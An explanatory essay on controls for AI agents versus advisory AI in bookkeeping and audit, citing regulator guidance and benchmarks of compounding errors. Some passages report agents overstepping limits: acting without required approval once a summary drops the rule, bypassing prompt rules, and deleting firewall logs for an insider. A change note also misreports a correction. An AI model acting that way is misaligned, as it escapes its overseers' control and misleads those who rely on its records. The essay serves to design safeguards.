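# Controls for AI systems that carry out multi-step work and keep state, compared with AI used for advice

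## What separates AI that advises from AI that carries out the work

People use AI systems for work in two broad ways. In advisory use, the system only informs a person, who then decides what to do and does the work. For example, a bookkeeper asks a chatbot why two balances differ, reads the answer and corrects the books. In workflow execution, the system performs several steps towards a goal, each building on earlier ones. For the same task, it fetches both sets of figures, compares them and posts the correction. Both uses can rely on the same AI model. They differ in the software around the model and the permissions a company gives it, so they need different safeguards.

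### The parts of a system

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt, using patterns learned from large amounts of text. On its own, it keeps nothing between requests. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, calls such models "stateless text processors" for this reason. A chatbot can follow a conversation only because the software around it resends the whole exchange to the model at every turn.

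All of that text has to fit in the model's context window, together with the instructions, any documents and the reply. The AI developer Anthropic compares the window to working memory in its documentation page *Context windows*. In June 2026 it gave the maximum for several of its Claude models as one million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, which Anthropic calls context rot. When a conversation is about to outgrow the window, the software can replace the earlier part with a summary, and the model then can't access anything the summary left out.

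Tools let a model do more than produce text. The model writes a structured request, for example to run a calculation, search a database or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, where it shapes the model's next output. Memory is storage outside the window, such as a file or a database, which the system can write to in one session and read in a later one.

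An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps without a person dictating each one. It is built by running a model with tools in a loop of request, result and next request. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop ends when the task is complete or it reaches a limit the designers set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

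However, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes "agentic AI" from "AI agents", terms that many people use interchangeably. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the OECD paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over longer periods with little supervision. Auditors in the United Kingdom will find the term used more broadly, to include single agents.

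That usage comes from the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator. The FRC also distinguishes two parts of an agentic system, the orchestrator and the workflow engine. A language model acts as the orchestrator. It interprets the goal, plans the work, combines the outputs of other components and proposes when to repeat a step. The workflow engine is rule-based software that tracks the system's current stage, calls the components in sequence, assembles their prompts, limits which tools they may call and handles recovery from errors. Designers can leave much of the plan to the orchestrator, or fix the plan themselves and let the orchestrator manage only its execution. Either way, the model makes proposals and the engine carries them out, so a firm that wants a strict limit, such as "no tool may write to the ledger", does better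 to put it in the engine than in the model's instructions.

### Controls, audits and the FRC's definitions

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an error or an unauthorised action. Companies used controls long before AI. For example, a payment limit prevents oversized payments, a monthly comparison of the books with the bank statement detects errors, and a reversing entry corrects them. For agents, IMDA identifies access controls (what the agent may see, use or change), guardrails (software that monitors and constrains its behaviour) and human approvals. It lists logging as a separate component.

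A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements. The auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. The opinion provides reasonable, not absolute, assurance. The FRC says the purpose of an audit is to reduce audit risk, the risk of giving a wrong opinion, to an acceptably low level. Auditors use AI on audits, and the companies they audit use it to keep their records. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* of March 2026 lists auditors' current and potential uses, from chatbots that answer audit teams' queries and tools that summarise meeting minutes to agentic tools that automate certain audit procedures.

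The FRC published the guidance on 30 March 2026 and, in its announcement *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), called it the first from any audit regulator in the world. The guidance defines agentic AI systems as those that can coordinate and carry out several tasks, or run several components, in pursuit of a goal and with some autonomy. They differ from other AI systems in that they pursue a goal across several steps without human instruction at each step. A non-agentic system may also contain several models, so the number of models does not determine whether a system is agentic.

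The same guidance defines a human in the loop as someone who steers, approves or checks what the system does or produces while it is running. In a non-agentic system, a person prompts each action individually and reviews it as appropriate. In an agentic system, the person may set the goal at the start, supply information, and then step in only at control points, the defined places in a workflow where someone must inspect, authorise or redirect the system. The FRC therefore distinguishes review, the examination of final outputs, from oversight, which happens at control points while the system is still working. A firm that says "we keep a human in the loop" could mean either review or oversight.

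### Three questions

Sorting systems into agentic and non-agentic is too coarse for choosing controls. Three narrower questions do better.

Who chooses an AI system's next step determines how much anyone can know beforehand about what the system will do. A person may choose the step at the time, the designers may set it in advance, or the model may choose it during the run. Anthropic mainly distinguishes between the last two. In what it calls workflows, models and tools follow code paths that the designers laid down, while in agents the model directs its own process and use of tools. IMDA also considers the person's role, which ranges from reviewing and approving every action to only observing, perhaps auditing the actions afterwards.

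Persistent state is whatever a system keeps from one step or session to the next and acts on later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that this covers far more than remembered facts. It includes lists of open tasks, permissions, login credentials, shared records and the conditions that trigger an action. Credentials show why the wider term is needed, because a stored one can go on granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. The survey draws its boundary at the end of a task, so an agent that works through a long job and then resets counts as stateless between tasks. That boundary is rather late for someone controlling a workflow, because an intermediate artefact, such as a file the system writes at step three and uses at step nine, can do damage within one task. The survey's other condition, that state is inert if nothing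 ever uses it, still applies within a task.

AI that carries out work can change things directly, for example by writing to a database instead of only reading it. IMDA treats this difference, along with how easily someone can reverse a change, as a factor in how severe the harm from a failure could be. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can move the meeting, but an email to an outside party is harder to take back. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, draw the same distinction between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. They rate autonomy and causal effect as separate dimensions of an agent, and autonomy alone would not distinguish those two advisers.

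The answers to these questions can vary independently. IMDA shows this for the first and third questions with four versions of a software engineering agent. One can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't write to any, so it has much freedom but little effect. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure, so it has little freedom but much effect. Of the other two, one is low on both and the other is high on both. Persistent state also varies independently. An agent may plan its own route, change live systems and then reset completely, while a calendar assistant may do nothing for months and then send one reminder because of a condition somebody saved earlier.

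Definitions that require several properties at once leave out systems that have only some of them. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying autonomous agents, requires four: persistent state, multi-step planning, use of tools, and freedom to act without approval of each step. It separates agents from chatbots because chatbots lack tools and persistent state, but many chatbots now have both. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) acknowledges that current chat assistants have both, and classifies a system by the role that memory and tools play in its behaviour, which is closer to what a person choosing controls needs to know.

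In the simplest form of advisory use, a person chooses each step, carries any information from one step to the next, and makes any changes to records. Workflow execution requires only that later steps build on earlier ones inside the system. The designers may have fixed the sequence of steps completely, and the system need not change anything outside itself. A single tool can therefore fit both definitions, in which case the label is not very informative.

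### Five borderline cases

The first case is a chatbot that remembers past conversations. It is an adviser on two of the three questions, because a person prompts each reply and the replies alter no business records. How to control it depends on the third question, what survives. Ding and colleagues count saved conversational memory as persistent state, and say someone must be able to trace where a stored fact came from, limit whom and what it applies to, revoke it, and delete it along with any copies. The FRC describes a milder form of the danger, in which an auditor uploads last year's memo as background for a task and the memo contains information about the company that is no longer accurate. With saved memory, the stale fact can enter without anybody uploading anything, and an auditor with two clients may receive an answer about one that draws on notes about the other. Reading each reply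 more carefully is a weak defence if the reader does not know which old facts the system used. Better controls are a list of memories that the user can inspect and correct, separate storage for each client, or no memory at all for work where old facts do harm.

A research assistant that reads fifty pages and returns a memo meets both definitions. It performs linked steps and keeps notes as it goes, but the person receives only something to read. In this case it matters most who chose the steps, and in particular who chose the fifty pages. The FRC gives an example of a simpler tool, which summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings for an auditor who already has them. The tool divides the minutes into indexed passages, summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across all the meetings, and combines the results with citations to the passages. The hypothetical firm in the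 example still requires the auditor to read the minutes, so the tool helps by directing the auditor's attention and perhaps by offering insights the auditor would have missed. If the assistant finds its own fifty pages, a reader can check the memo against every page it cites and still miss a contradictory page that the assistant never opened. The person then also needs the search terms and the list of rejected sources, or has to set the list of sources beforehand.

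A tool that edits a spreadsheet on request has hardly any freedom, since it makes one change per instruction and then stops. It may have no memory of its own. But it changes the spreadsheet, so the third question is the deciding one. Suppose it is told to remove duplicate rows and deletes two genuine invoices for the same amount on the same day. It then reports that it has removed two duplicates, which sounds right, and a reviewer would have to open the file to find the mistake. The tool should work on a copy or show the affected cells before it saves, and it should have write access only to the sheets the job requires. How strict these controls should be depends on what the spreadsheet is used for. IMDA gives writing to a database as an example of a significant step that calls for human approval in a shared workflow. A spreadsheet from which staff prepare the accounts deserves similar treatment,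 but a scratch sheet does not.

The fourth case is a fixed workflow with no freedom of route, and the FRC supplies a close match. Its second worked example is a tool that picks out the contracts most likely to involve misstated revenue, so that the auditor can test those. The workflow runs as follows:

1. The tool splits the uploaded contracts into indexed passages.
2. A language model extracts specified content from each contract. Some of it is unambiguous, such as the word "refund" or a length over a set limit, and the tool records it directly.
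3. The model evaluates the rest against a separate prewritten prompt for each sign of risk, for example whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time.
4. A calculation component turns the recorded signs into a risk score for each contract.
5. Contracts above a threshold become the sample that the auditor tests.

The FRC describes the tool's agency as "bounded within an entirely human-designed workflow". The only discretion the tool has is to refer a doubtful extraction or evaluation to a person. It also changes nothing in the company's books. The deciding factor in this case is the output that each step passes to the next. If the model misses a refund clause at step two, the contract's score is too low and the contract may never reach the auditor, who by default does not check each contract's classification. Controls therefore have to cover the extracts and evaluations themselves.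 The fixed workflow makes this practical because a firm can test each prompt separately before anyone uses the tool, as the one in the example does when it approves the tool.

An agent that drafts payments for a person to release is the opposite arrangement. It may choose its own steps as it gathers invoices, matches them to orders and fills the payment queue, but money moves only when the person releases it. The third question is therefore the deciding one, and the release is the main control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call this a mediated environment, one where the agent affects the outside world only through human intermediaries, and their matrix rates a given degree of control lower there than in a physical environment. (Their scheme has no obvious place for a bank transfer that software makes by itself, which is neither simulated, nor mediated, nor an act on tangible objects.) The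 mediation is real only if the agent lacks the means to release a payment. An instruction not to release one is a weaker control. IMDA, discussing an open-source agent platform named OpenClaw, advises companies to enforce approval at the system level where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. A second gap, which is easier to overlook, opens if the agent can also edit suppliers' bank details. The person releasing the payment then sees the right name and amount beside an account number that the agent has changed, so the agent's other write permissions need the same scrutiny as the payment itself.

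### One supplier account, done twice

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two uses. A company's ledger shows that it owes a supplier £43,700, but the supplier's monthly statement shows £48,200. Reconciling the account means explaining the £4,500 difference and correcting any errors in the ledger. There are three causes. The company never recorded an invoice for £3,600. It also sent a payment of £1,500 that the supplier had not received when it prepared the statement. Finally, the supplier issued a credit note for £600, which reduces the debt, but the company has not recorded it. The first two add £5,100 to the difference and the credit note reduces it by £600, leaving £4,500.

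In the first version, a clerk pastes both lists into a chatbot without memory and asks what explains the gap. The chatbot names the three items and suggests two entries. The clerk finds the invoice, confirms with the warehouse that the goods arrived, finds the credit note, and posts both entries. She leaves the payment alone because it is already correct in the ledger.

In the second version, she gives an agent the goal of reconciling the account and access to the ledger and the accounts mailbox. The agent converts the supplier's statement into a table, matches it line by line with the ledger, searches the mailbox for the missing documents, posts the two entries, writes an explanatory note and marks the account as reconciled. It also saves a rule for next time that references from this supplier ending in C are credit notes.

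In both versions, the ledger now shows £46,700 and the remaining £1,500 is the payment on its way, but everything else is different.

| What exists at the end | After advice | After the agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries | Two, which the clerk posted under her own login | Two, which the agent posted under the login the company gave it |
| Working files | The clerk's own schedule of differences; the chat, if she saved it | The converted statement, the file of matched lines, the explanatory note |
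| Task status | None, unless the clerk updates the checklist | "Reconciled", visible to anyone who relies on the checklist |
| Carried into next month | The clerk's schedule and what she learned | The agent's files and its rule about references ending in C |
| Record of the work | The documents the clerk kept | A session log of instructions, tool calls, results and replies, if the company keeps one |
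| Confirmation that the goods arrived | The clerk's call to the warehouse | None |

Anyone who checked only the ledger would miss the last row, because the entries agree to the penny. The saved rule is even harder to notice. It did no harm this month because the agent had the credit note itself to work from. But if the supplier ends an ordinary invoice number in C next month, the agent may subtract that invoice from what is owed instead of adding it.

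## How errors build up in files and memory

A mistake can reach later work through a saved rule, like the one about references ending in C, or more simply through the working files. An agent writes a file at one step and reads it at a later one, and nothing in the file shows which figures it copied correctly and which it misread.

The agent might convert the supplier's statement into a table and mistakenly merge two neighbouring lines, the invoice for £3,600 and the credit note for £600, into a single invoice for £3,000.

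1. The table still adds up to £48,200, so a check of its total against the statement finds nothing wrong.
2. The agent matches the table with the ledger. It finds a missing invoice for £3,000 and the payment of £1,500, which together explain the £4,500 difference exactly.
3. It finds the invoice number in the mailbox, doesn't compare the amounts, and posts £3,000. The ledger now shows £46,700, which happens to be the right balance.
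4. It writes an explanatory note and marks the account as reconciled.
5. A month later it comes across the credit note, sees correctly that the ledger doesn't contain it, and posts it. The ledger is now £600 too low, and the company will underpay its supplier.

The agent made one mistake in the conversion and missed one chance to catch it at step three. The entry that made the balance wrong was reasonable given the records at that point. By then the table, the ledger entry and the note all rested on the same misreading, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

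### How the parts of a system combine

The FRC calls this kind of problem "combination risk" because it comes from the way components work together, or from one component repeatedly processing its own output. Its guidance divides the risk into amplification, information distortion and interface failure.

Amplification occurs when later processing magnifies an initially insignificant error. A case in *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks published in November, shows how small the first error can be. An agent running the Kimi K3 model had to check the contracts of three employees involved in a fraud investigation, then file a high-priority alert naming those whose contracts expired before 31 December 2025. It treated 29 October 2025 as later than 31 December 2025 and left one employee out. Anyone using the alert would have had no reason to suspect a missing name.

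Information can become distorted even when each component works as it should. For example, one component might summarise a contract clause, "refundable within 14 days if unopened", as "refundable in limited cases". The next component has to fill in a yes-or-no field, and enters "yes". A calculation that reads the field will then treat the whole sale as refundable. This is harder to test for than a malfunction, because both components can pass when a firm tests them separately.

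Interface failures occur when components don't communicate as intended. A data transfer may fail, or two components may interpret the same content differently, for example when one exports amounts in thousands of pounds and the next reads them as pounds. Ordinary software can catch many of these failures by checking units, formats and record counts at each handover. A checking component can also fail, which the FRC would count as a performance risk of that component.

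### When a summary replaces the conversation

Another weak point in long runs is compaction, the use of summaries to free up space in the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, among the systems that do this. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is routine in long runs, and systems often trigger it well before the window is full.

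The FRC warns that repeated compression can alter the meaning of the original request and lead the orchestrator to issue instructions that misstate the goal. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) reports similar complaints from users of coding agents, including that the agents revive approaches the user had rejected, redo finished work, and act on plans still awaiting approval.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (March 2026) measured how much a model loses when its conversation is repeatedly summarised. The researchers placed 20 project requirements in a conversation of 88 turns, then simulated a long session by summarising it, adding work, and summarising the summary. After three rounds, the model got 46% of the requirements right and had lost 53%. The requirements all departed from the usual choice, such as by specifying an older version of a programming language, and the model went back to the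 usual choice without expressing doubt. In accounting, a client might depreciate its vans over four years when most companies use five. If the summary leaves that out, the agent will probably produce a five-year schedule, and only someone who remembers the client's policy will notice the error.

Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) points out that a summary of progress naturally covers what the agent has done and what remains, but not what it must not do or whose approval it needs. In one of its cases, the summary kept the goal of restoring a failed service and the fact that an earlier version was available, but left out the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. In its tests, agents never violated their constraints when the summary kept them, but the violation rate rose to 87% when the summary omitted them. The violations therefore resulted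 from what the summary left out, not from compaction itself, and a company can act on what its summaries contain.

An agent can recover some of what a summary drops by re-reading its files. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that the goal and progress survive in its experiments for this reason, but rules that exist only in the conversation are lost if the summary leaves them out. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that errors of this kind cannot be detected from the compacted text alone, so any check has to use an earlier record.

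### Stale and false memories

Memory that lasts between sessions has the same weakness over a longer period. *DyadMem* (October 2026), a benchmark of 20 models, measures how well models use memories separately from how well they manage them. With the correct memories supplied, the models answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly. When they had to build, update and search the memory themselves, the average fell to 57% for proprietary models and 48% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models captured only about 15% of what they should have stored, and little more than half of what they stored was correct.

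A fact can also be true when an agent saves it but false by the time the agent uses it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied this in *The Delegation Danger Band*, using agents that hand part of a job to a sub-agent. Every sub-agent received enough evidence to work out the answer. Some received only this evidence, some also received the parent agent's current conclusion, and others received the evidence, the current conclusion and up to 32 copies of an earlier conclusion that the parent had since dropped. The researchers used small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

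When given 32 stale copies, the 1.7-billion-parameter model chose the outdated conclusion about half the time, and its accuracy fell 19 points below that of the same model starting fresh. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose it only 2 to 3% of the time. But with the current conclusion removed and only the stale one left, the four models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters followed it in 69 to 97% of cases, although the evidence for the right answer was still there. The stronger models had evidently resisted by comparing the two notes. The experiment can't settle how today's far larger leading models would behave, but it suggests that an old note is most dangerous when nobody has written a newer one.

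The agent made up the rule about references ending in C from one month's documents, and no other entry contradicts it.

### DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) measures how much damage can build up in files alone, without memory or compaction. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles and recipes. Each environment has a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't require.

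To score thousands of edits without writing a model answer for each, the researchers paired every edit with one that reverses it. In one accounting environment, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the document's content and compares it with the original. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers a recipe's score by many points, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all.

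Each interaction was a fresh session in which the model saw only the current documents and one instruction, so an error could reach the next step only through the files. A company that resets its agent after every task removes stale memory and lossy summaries, but errors can still pass from one task to the next through files.

The study tested 19 models. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of them. The next part explains how the last column is calculated.

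| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | Predicted for 20 from a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39.4 |

After 20 interactions, the 19 models had lost about half of the content on average, and the best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost about a quarter. Results varied widely by domain. Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for delegated work in a domain if it scored at least 98 at the end. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models met this threshold, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

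Stronger models also made errors that are harder to see. Much of the damage from the weakest models was missing content, which a reader may notice because the document shrinks. For the two Claude 4.6 models, missing content accounted for only 22 to 27% of the loss, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. Scores were also lower for longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000.

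Four GPT models all did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Scores fell by about six points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. With tools, the models processed two to five times as much input text, and they often retyped whole files even though they could have searched and replaced text instead. The researchers caution that they used a basic harness (the software that runs the model and its tools), not an optimised agent system.

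Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft gives no figure for the reduction. The scores are best read as a measure of performance when neither people nor software check the files between steps.

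The method is also limited to reversible edits. It measures whether content survives, so a model could make an edit badly and still score well if the result was easy to undo. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which probably inflates the scores.

### Does the damage compound?

All four models in the table scored higher after ten round trips than they would have at a constant rate of loss, which people often assume when explaining long workflows. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% of a document in one round trip. If it had lost the same share of the remainder each time, it would have preserved 0.968^10, or about 72%, after ten, but it scored 80.9. A constant rate would also have put GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 within two points of each other, but they finished almost 16 apart.

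Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a drop of at least ten points in one round trip. These failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss, though many runs had none. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 38.1% had at least one by the end.

When runs are this unequal, their average falls more slowly than the formula predicts. Suppose, for illustration, that four documents in five survive every round trip intact, and the fifth loses 16% of its remaining content each time. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten it is 83.5%, because the fragile documents lose a smaller amount each time as they shrink, while the others stay intact.

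Repetition probably flattens the curve too. Most environments had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips repeated earlier tasks. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 finished with a score of 87.1 when it repeated the same edit ten times and 66.9 when the edits varied. Gemini's scores fit this explanation. It scored 83.9 after six round trips, close to the 82.3 that constant loss predicts, and lost only three more points in the last four. Laban and colleagues suspect that ten different edits would have done more damage. When they extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60, so the flattening does not mean that the losses stop.

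Errors accumulate, but a firm can't estimate the total by testing one step and raising its success rate to the power of the number of steps. It has to test the full length of the workflow, with the same variety of steps as the real work. It should look at the worst runs as well as the average, because a reviewer who samples a few files may pick only intact ones.

### From AccountingBench to the models of late 2026

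Accounting offers a natural version of the same experiment because each month's books start from the previous month's balances. In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, used this in AccountingBench, a benchmark in which models had to close a company's books month after month. The trade publication ifa reported that the benchmark used one year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' work with that of a certified public accountant. The models were accurate early in the year but became less accurate later.

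AccountingBench no longer measures what current AI can do, since newer models have replaced all those it tested. Its design is still instructive because a model that does individual bookkeeping tasks well may do poorly when it has to build on its own earlier entries.

AI models have clearly improved at individual tasks. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, runs a benchmark of questions on work such as classifying transactions and reconciling bank accounts. The top score among 19 models in an early round was 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. By August 2026, the best of 42 models had reached 84.2%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). But the questions are separate, so a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the next. File editing has improved even faster. On DELEGATE-52, the score after 20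 interactions rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, two models that Laban and colleagues place 16 months apart.

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer in design to AccountingBench and uses newer models. It consists of 11 professional projects, reconstructed from real materials and divided into 150 subtasks. The agent keeps its working files from one subtask to the next, new documents and client feedback arrive along the way, and nobody replaces a faulty file with a correct one. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 79.8 out of 100 on the subtasks and scoring 65.0 on the final package. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 63.7 on the package. All seven systems scored lower on the package than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points.

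Inherited errors don't explain that whole gap, because the final assessment also includes harder requirements, such as files that agree with each other and that the client can act on. The individual cases are more informative. In an audit of a company's IT controls, GPT-5.6 Sol revised its summary to say that nobody had verified that the data was complete, but left the claim of a complete sample in its detailed workpaper. In a financial review, the GLM 5.2 model recorded a corrected payment in its change note but left the old amount in the schedule that fed the calculation. Someone who read only the note would conclude that the agent had made the correction.

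Newer agents can also repair their own earlier work, so errors do not always accumulate. In a forensic accounting project, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it never submitted the required workbook of transactions. During the third subtask, it found that the workbook was missing and rebuilt all 3,327 rows from data it had kept. Its final package scored 84.1, the highest score on that project.

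AI products had mixed results editing ordinary office files in September 2026. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three products on 170 tasks and accepted an output only if the agent had made every required change and left everything else alone. The products passed between 58% and 86% of the simple tasks. OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, changed the right cells in all 50 simple tasks but failed eight because a hidden worksheet had become visible. No product passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, which involved linked changes across a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document.

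The score of zero out of 50 makes the results look worse than they are, because a single failed check fails the whole task, some checks may reject a legitimate alternative, and Wu and Wu did not have people assess the outputs. People also do badly under strict scoring. In *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026), human annotators asked to make fully specified formatting changes in Word passed 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 62.9% for the best agent.

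The kind of mistake matters more here than the pass rate. In one of Wu and Wu's cases, an agent reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its result, which stays correct only until someone updates the underlying figures. In another, the agent changed a rule so that a 15-minute delay counted as late, but left a flight with that delay marked as on time.

In *MBABench-2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, 85% of failed attempts by the strongest systems, the Claude and GPT agents, came from misreading the material or from poor professional judgement. Only 13% came from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet, compared with 47% for the other agents. This suggests that better models make fewer of the errors that software finds easily, such as broken formulas. But if an agent misreads the material at the first step, the spreadsheet can calculate correctly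 from a wrong premise.

### Controls on files and memory

The most useful control is to check each intermediate file against the original source instead of against another file from the same run. In the supplier example, comparing each line of the table with the supplier's statement would reveal the error immediately, whereas comparing the table with the ledger, or the note with the table, would make it look correct. The best time for this check is straight after any step that converts, extracts or summarises information, before other files depend on the result. Software can compare line counts, amounts and dates. Checking counts alone is not enough, because much of the damage from strong models is content that is present but wrong. A person or a second tool has to check anything that depends on interpretation.

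Saved versions make such checks possible later. The company keeps the original where the agent can't write to it and saves a copy of the working file after each step. Most of the loss in DELEGATE-52 happened in a few large drops, so comparing each version with the one before has a good chance of showing where a file went wrong. The comparison should cover everything the agent had no reason to touch, including formulas and hidden sheets. The agent can then restart from the last sound copy. Restoring a file doesn't undo a payment or an email, so those actions need controls on permissions and reversibility.

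That comparison is easier if the agent changes little. Zhu, Lim and Kan's *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that models asked to fix a bug in a program often rewrote working code around it. In one example, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines when changing one was enough. An instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess editing by about a third, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The study covers short programs, so the figures may not apply to ledgers, but the instruction is easy to try.

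To keep the agent's goal from drifting, the company can keep a record of the goal and the state of the work outside the conversation. A person writes the part that must not change: the goal, the limits, the client's unusual policies and the outstanding approvals. The agent can read this part but not edit it. The workflow engine puts it back into the context after every compaction, so the prohibitions recorded there stay in the context even if the summary omits them. The company can test this arrangement with the method from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which takes a successful run, compacts the context partway through, and checks whether the agent can still finish the task.

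The agent maintains the other part of the record, which covers what it has established and where each fact came from. *Mint-Agent* (2026), a system for financial research, keeps such an "evidence ledger". In one run of 37 steps, the system encountered blocked documents, pages for the wrong quarter and a mistaken averaging period, but the figures it had verified stayed in the ledger with their sources, and it could reproduce the final result from them. Its developers chose that run as a successful example, so it shows that the method can work but is little evidence of how often it does. A status record can also become outdated. In one DeliverBench project, the closing memo recorded that some data had arrived, while the task register still gave the missing data as the reason for the delay. Each new fact should therefore replace the entry it makes outdated, and someone should compare the record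 with the files before relying on it.

With fewer steps, there are fewer chances for a large error. Where possible, the agent should produce each output directly from the source instead of editing an edited copy. If three reports need the same ledger in different arrangements, making each from the ledger is safer than turning the first into the second and the second into the third. Smaller inputs help for similar reasons. Removing the irrelevant documents in DELEGATE-52 raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Splitting a job among many sub-agents, however, adds handovers. Hu and Ramachandran's results favour passing on a selected set of current conclusions instead of the whole history. On their synthetic tasks, selection raised average accuracy by 21 points, but the experimenters knew which conclusion was current. The gain should be smaller in a real system that has to work this out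 for itself.

Memory entries need an expiry date, along with the source and scope that Ding and colleagues call for. The right period depends on the fact: a supplier's address might stay valid for a year before someone has to confirm it again, while an invoice's status should expire when the month closes. When a fact changes, the system should overwrite the old entry, or add the new one and mark the old one as superseded. Otherwise, nothing in memory contradicts the old entry. Firms can test whether a system does this before relying on it. *STALE* (2026) gives a system an old fact and later evidence that overrides it, then asks questions that show which one the system uses.

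An expiry date is not enough for a rule the agent has inferred itself, because the rule may be wrong from the first day. If the agent infers from a single document that "references ending in C are credit notes", it should save the rule as a proposal, together with that document. The software should keep the rule out of later runs until the clerk has confirmed it with the supplier.

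## Permission to act and the ability to undo

Checking files against their sources catches errors, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do before anyone checks. Permissions limit which records the agent can read and change, and the ability to undo its work limits the lasting harm from a mistake.

An advisory tool mainly needs limits on what it may read. If a chatbot that answers staff questions can search the payroll files, anyone who asks the right question can learn a colleague's salary. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes a harder case in which a user is allowed to see two sets of data separately but not what they reveal together. For example, a list of staff absence dates and an anonymous list of medical claims might each be harmless alone, but a tool that matches the dates could reveal who made a claim.

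A system that carries out work needs those limits too, along with limits on what it may change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives an agent write access to every file on its devices so that it can install software updates. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent has the access to do so and deletes them. The agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out using agents for much of the work on a company's ledger.

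### Limiting an agent's authority

An agent that works under a clerk's login has all of her permissions, and nobody can tell its entries from hers. If it has its own identity, the company can give it fewer permissions and withdraw them without locking her out. The six agencies recommend a distinct identity for each agent, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. They also describe how attackers can steal the keys that agents use to identify themselves, particularly if a company never changes the keys or shares one among several agents. The US standards agency NIST points out that identity systems have had many such problems for decades.

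There is less agreement on how long an agent's identity should last. In February 2026, NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which it asked whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or depend on the task. The centre has since published a summary of the replies but is still collecting comments.

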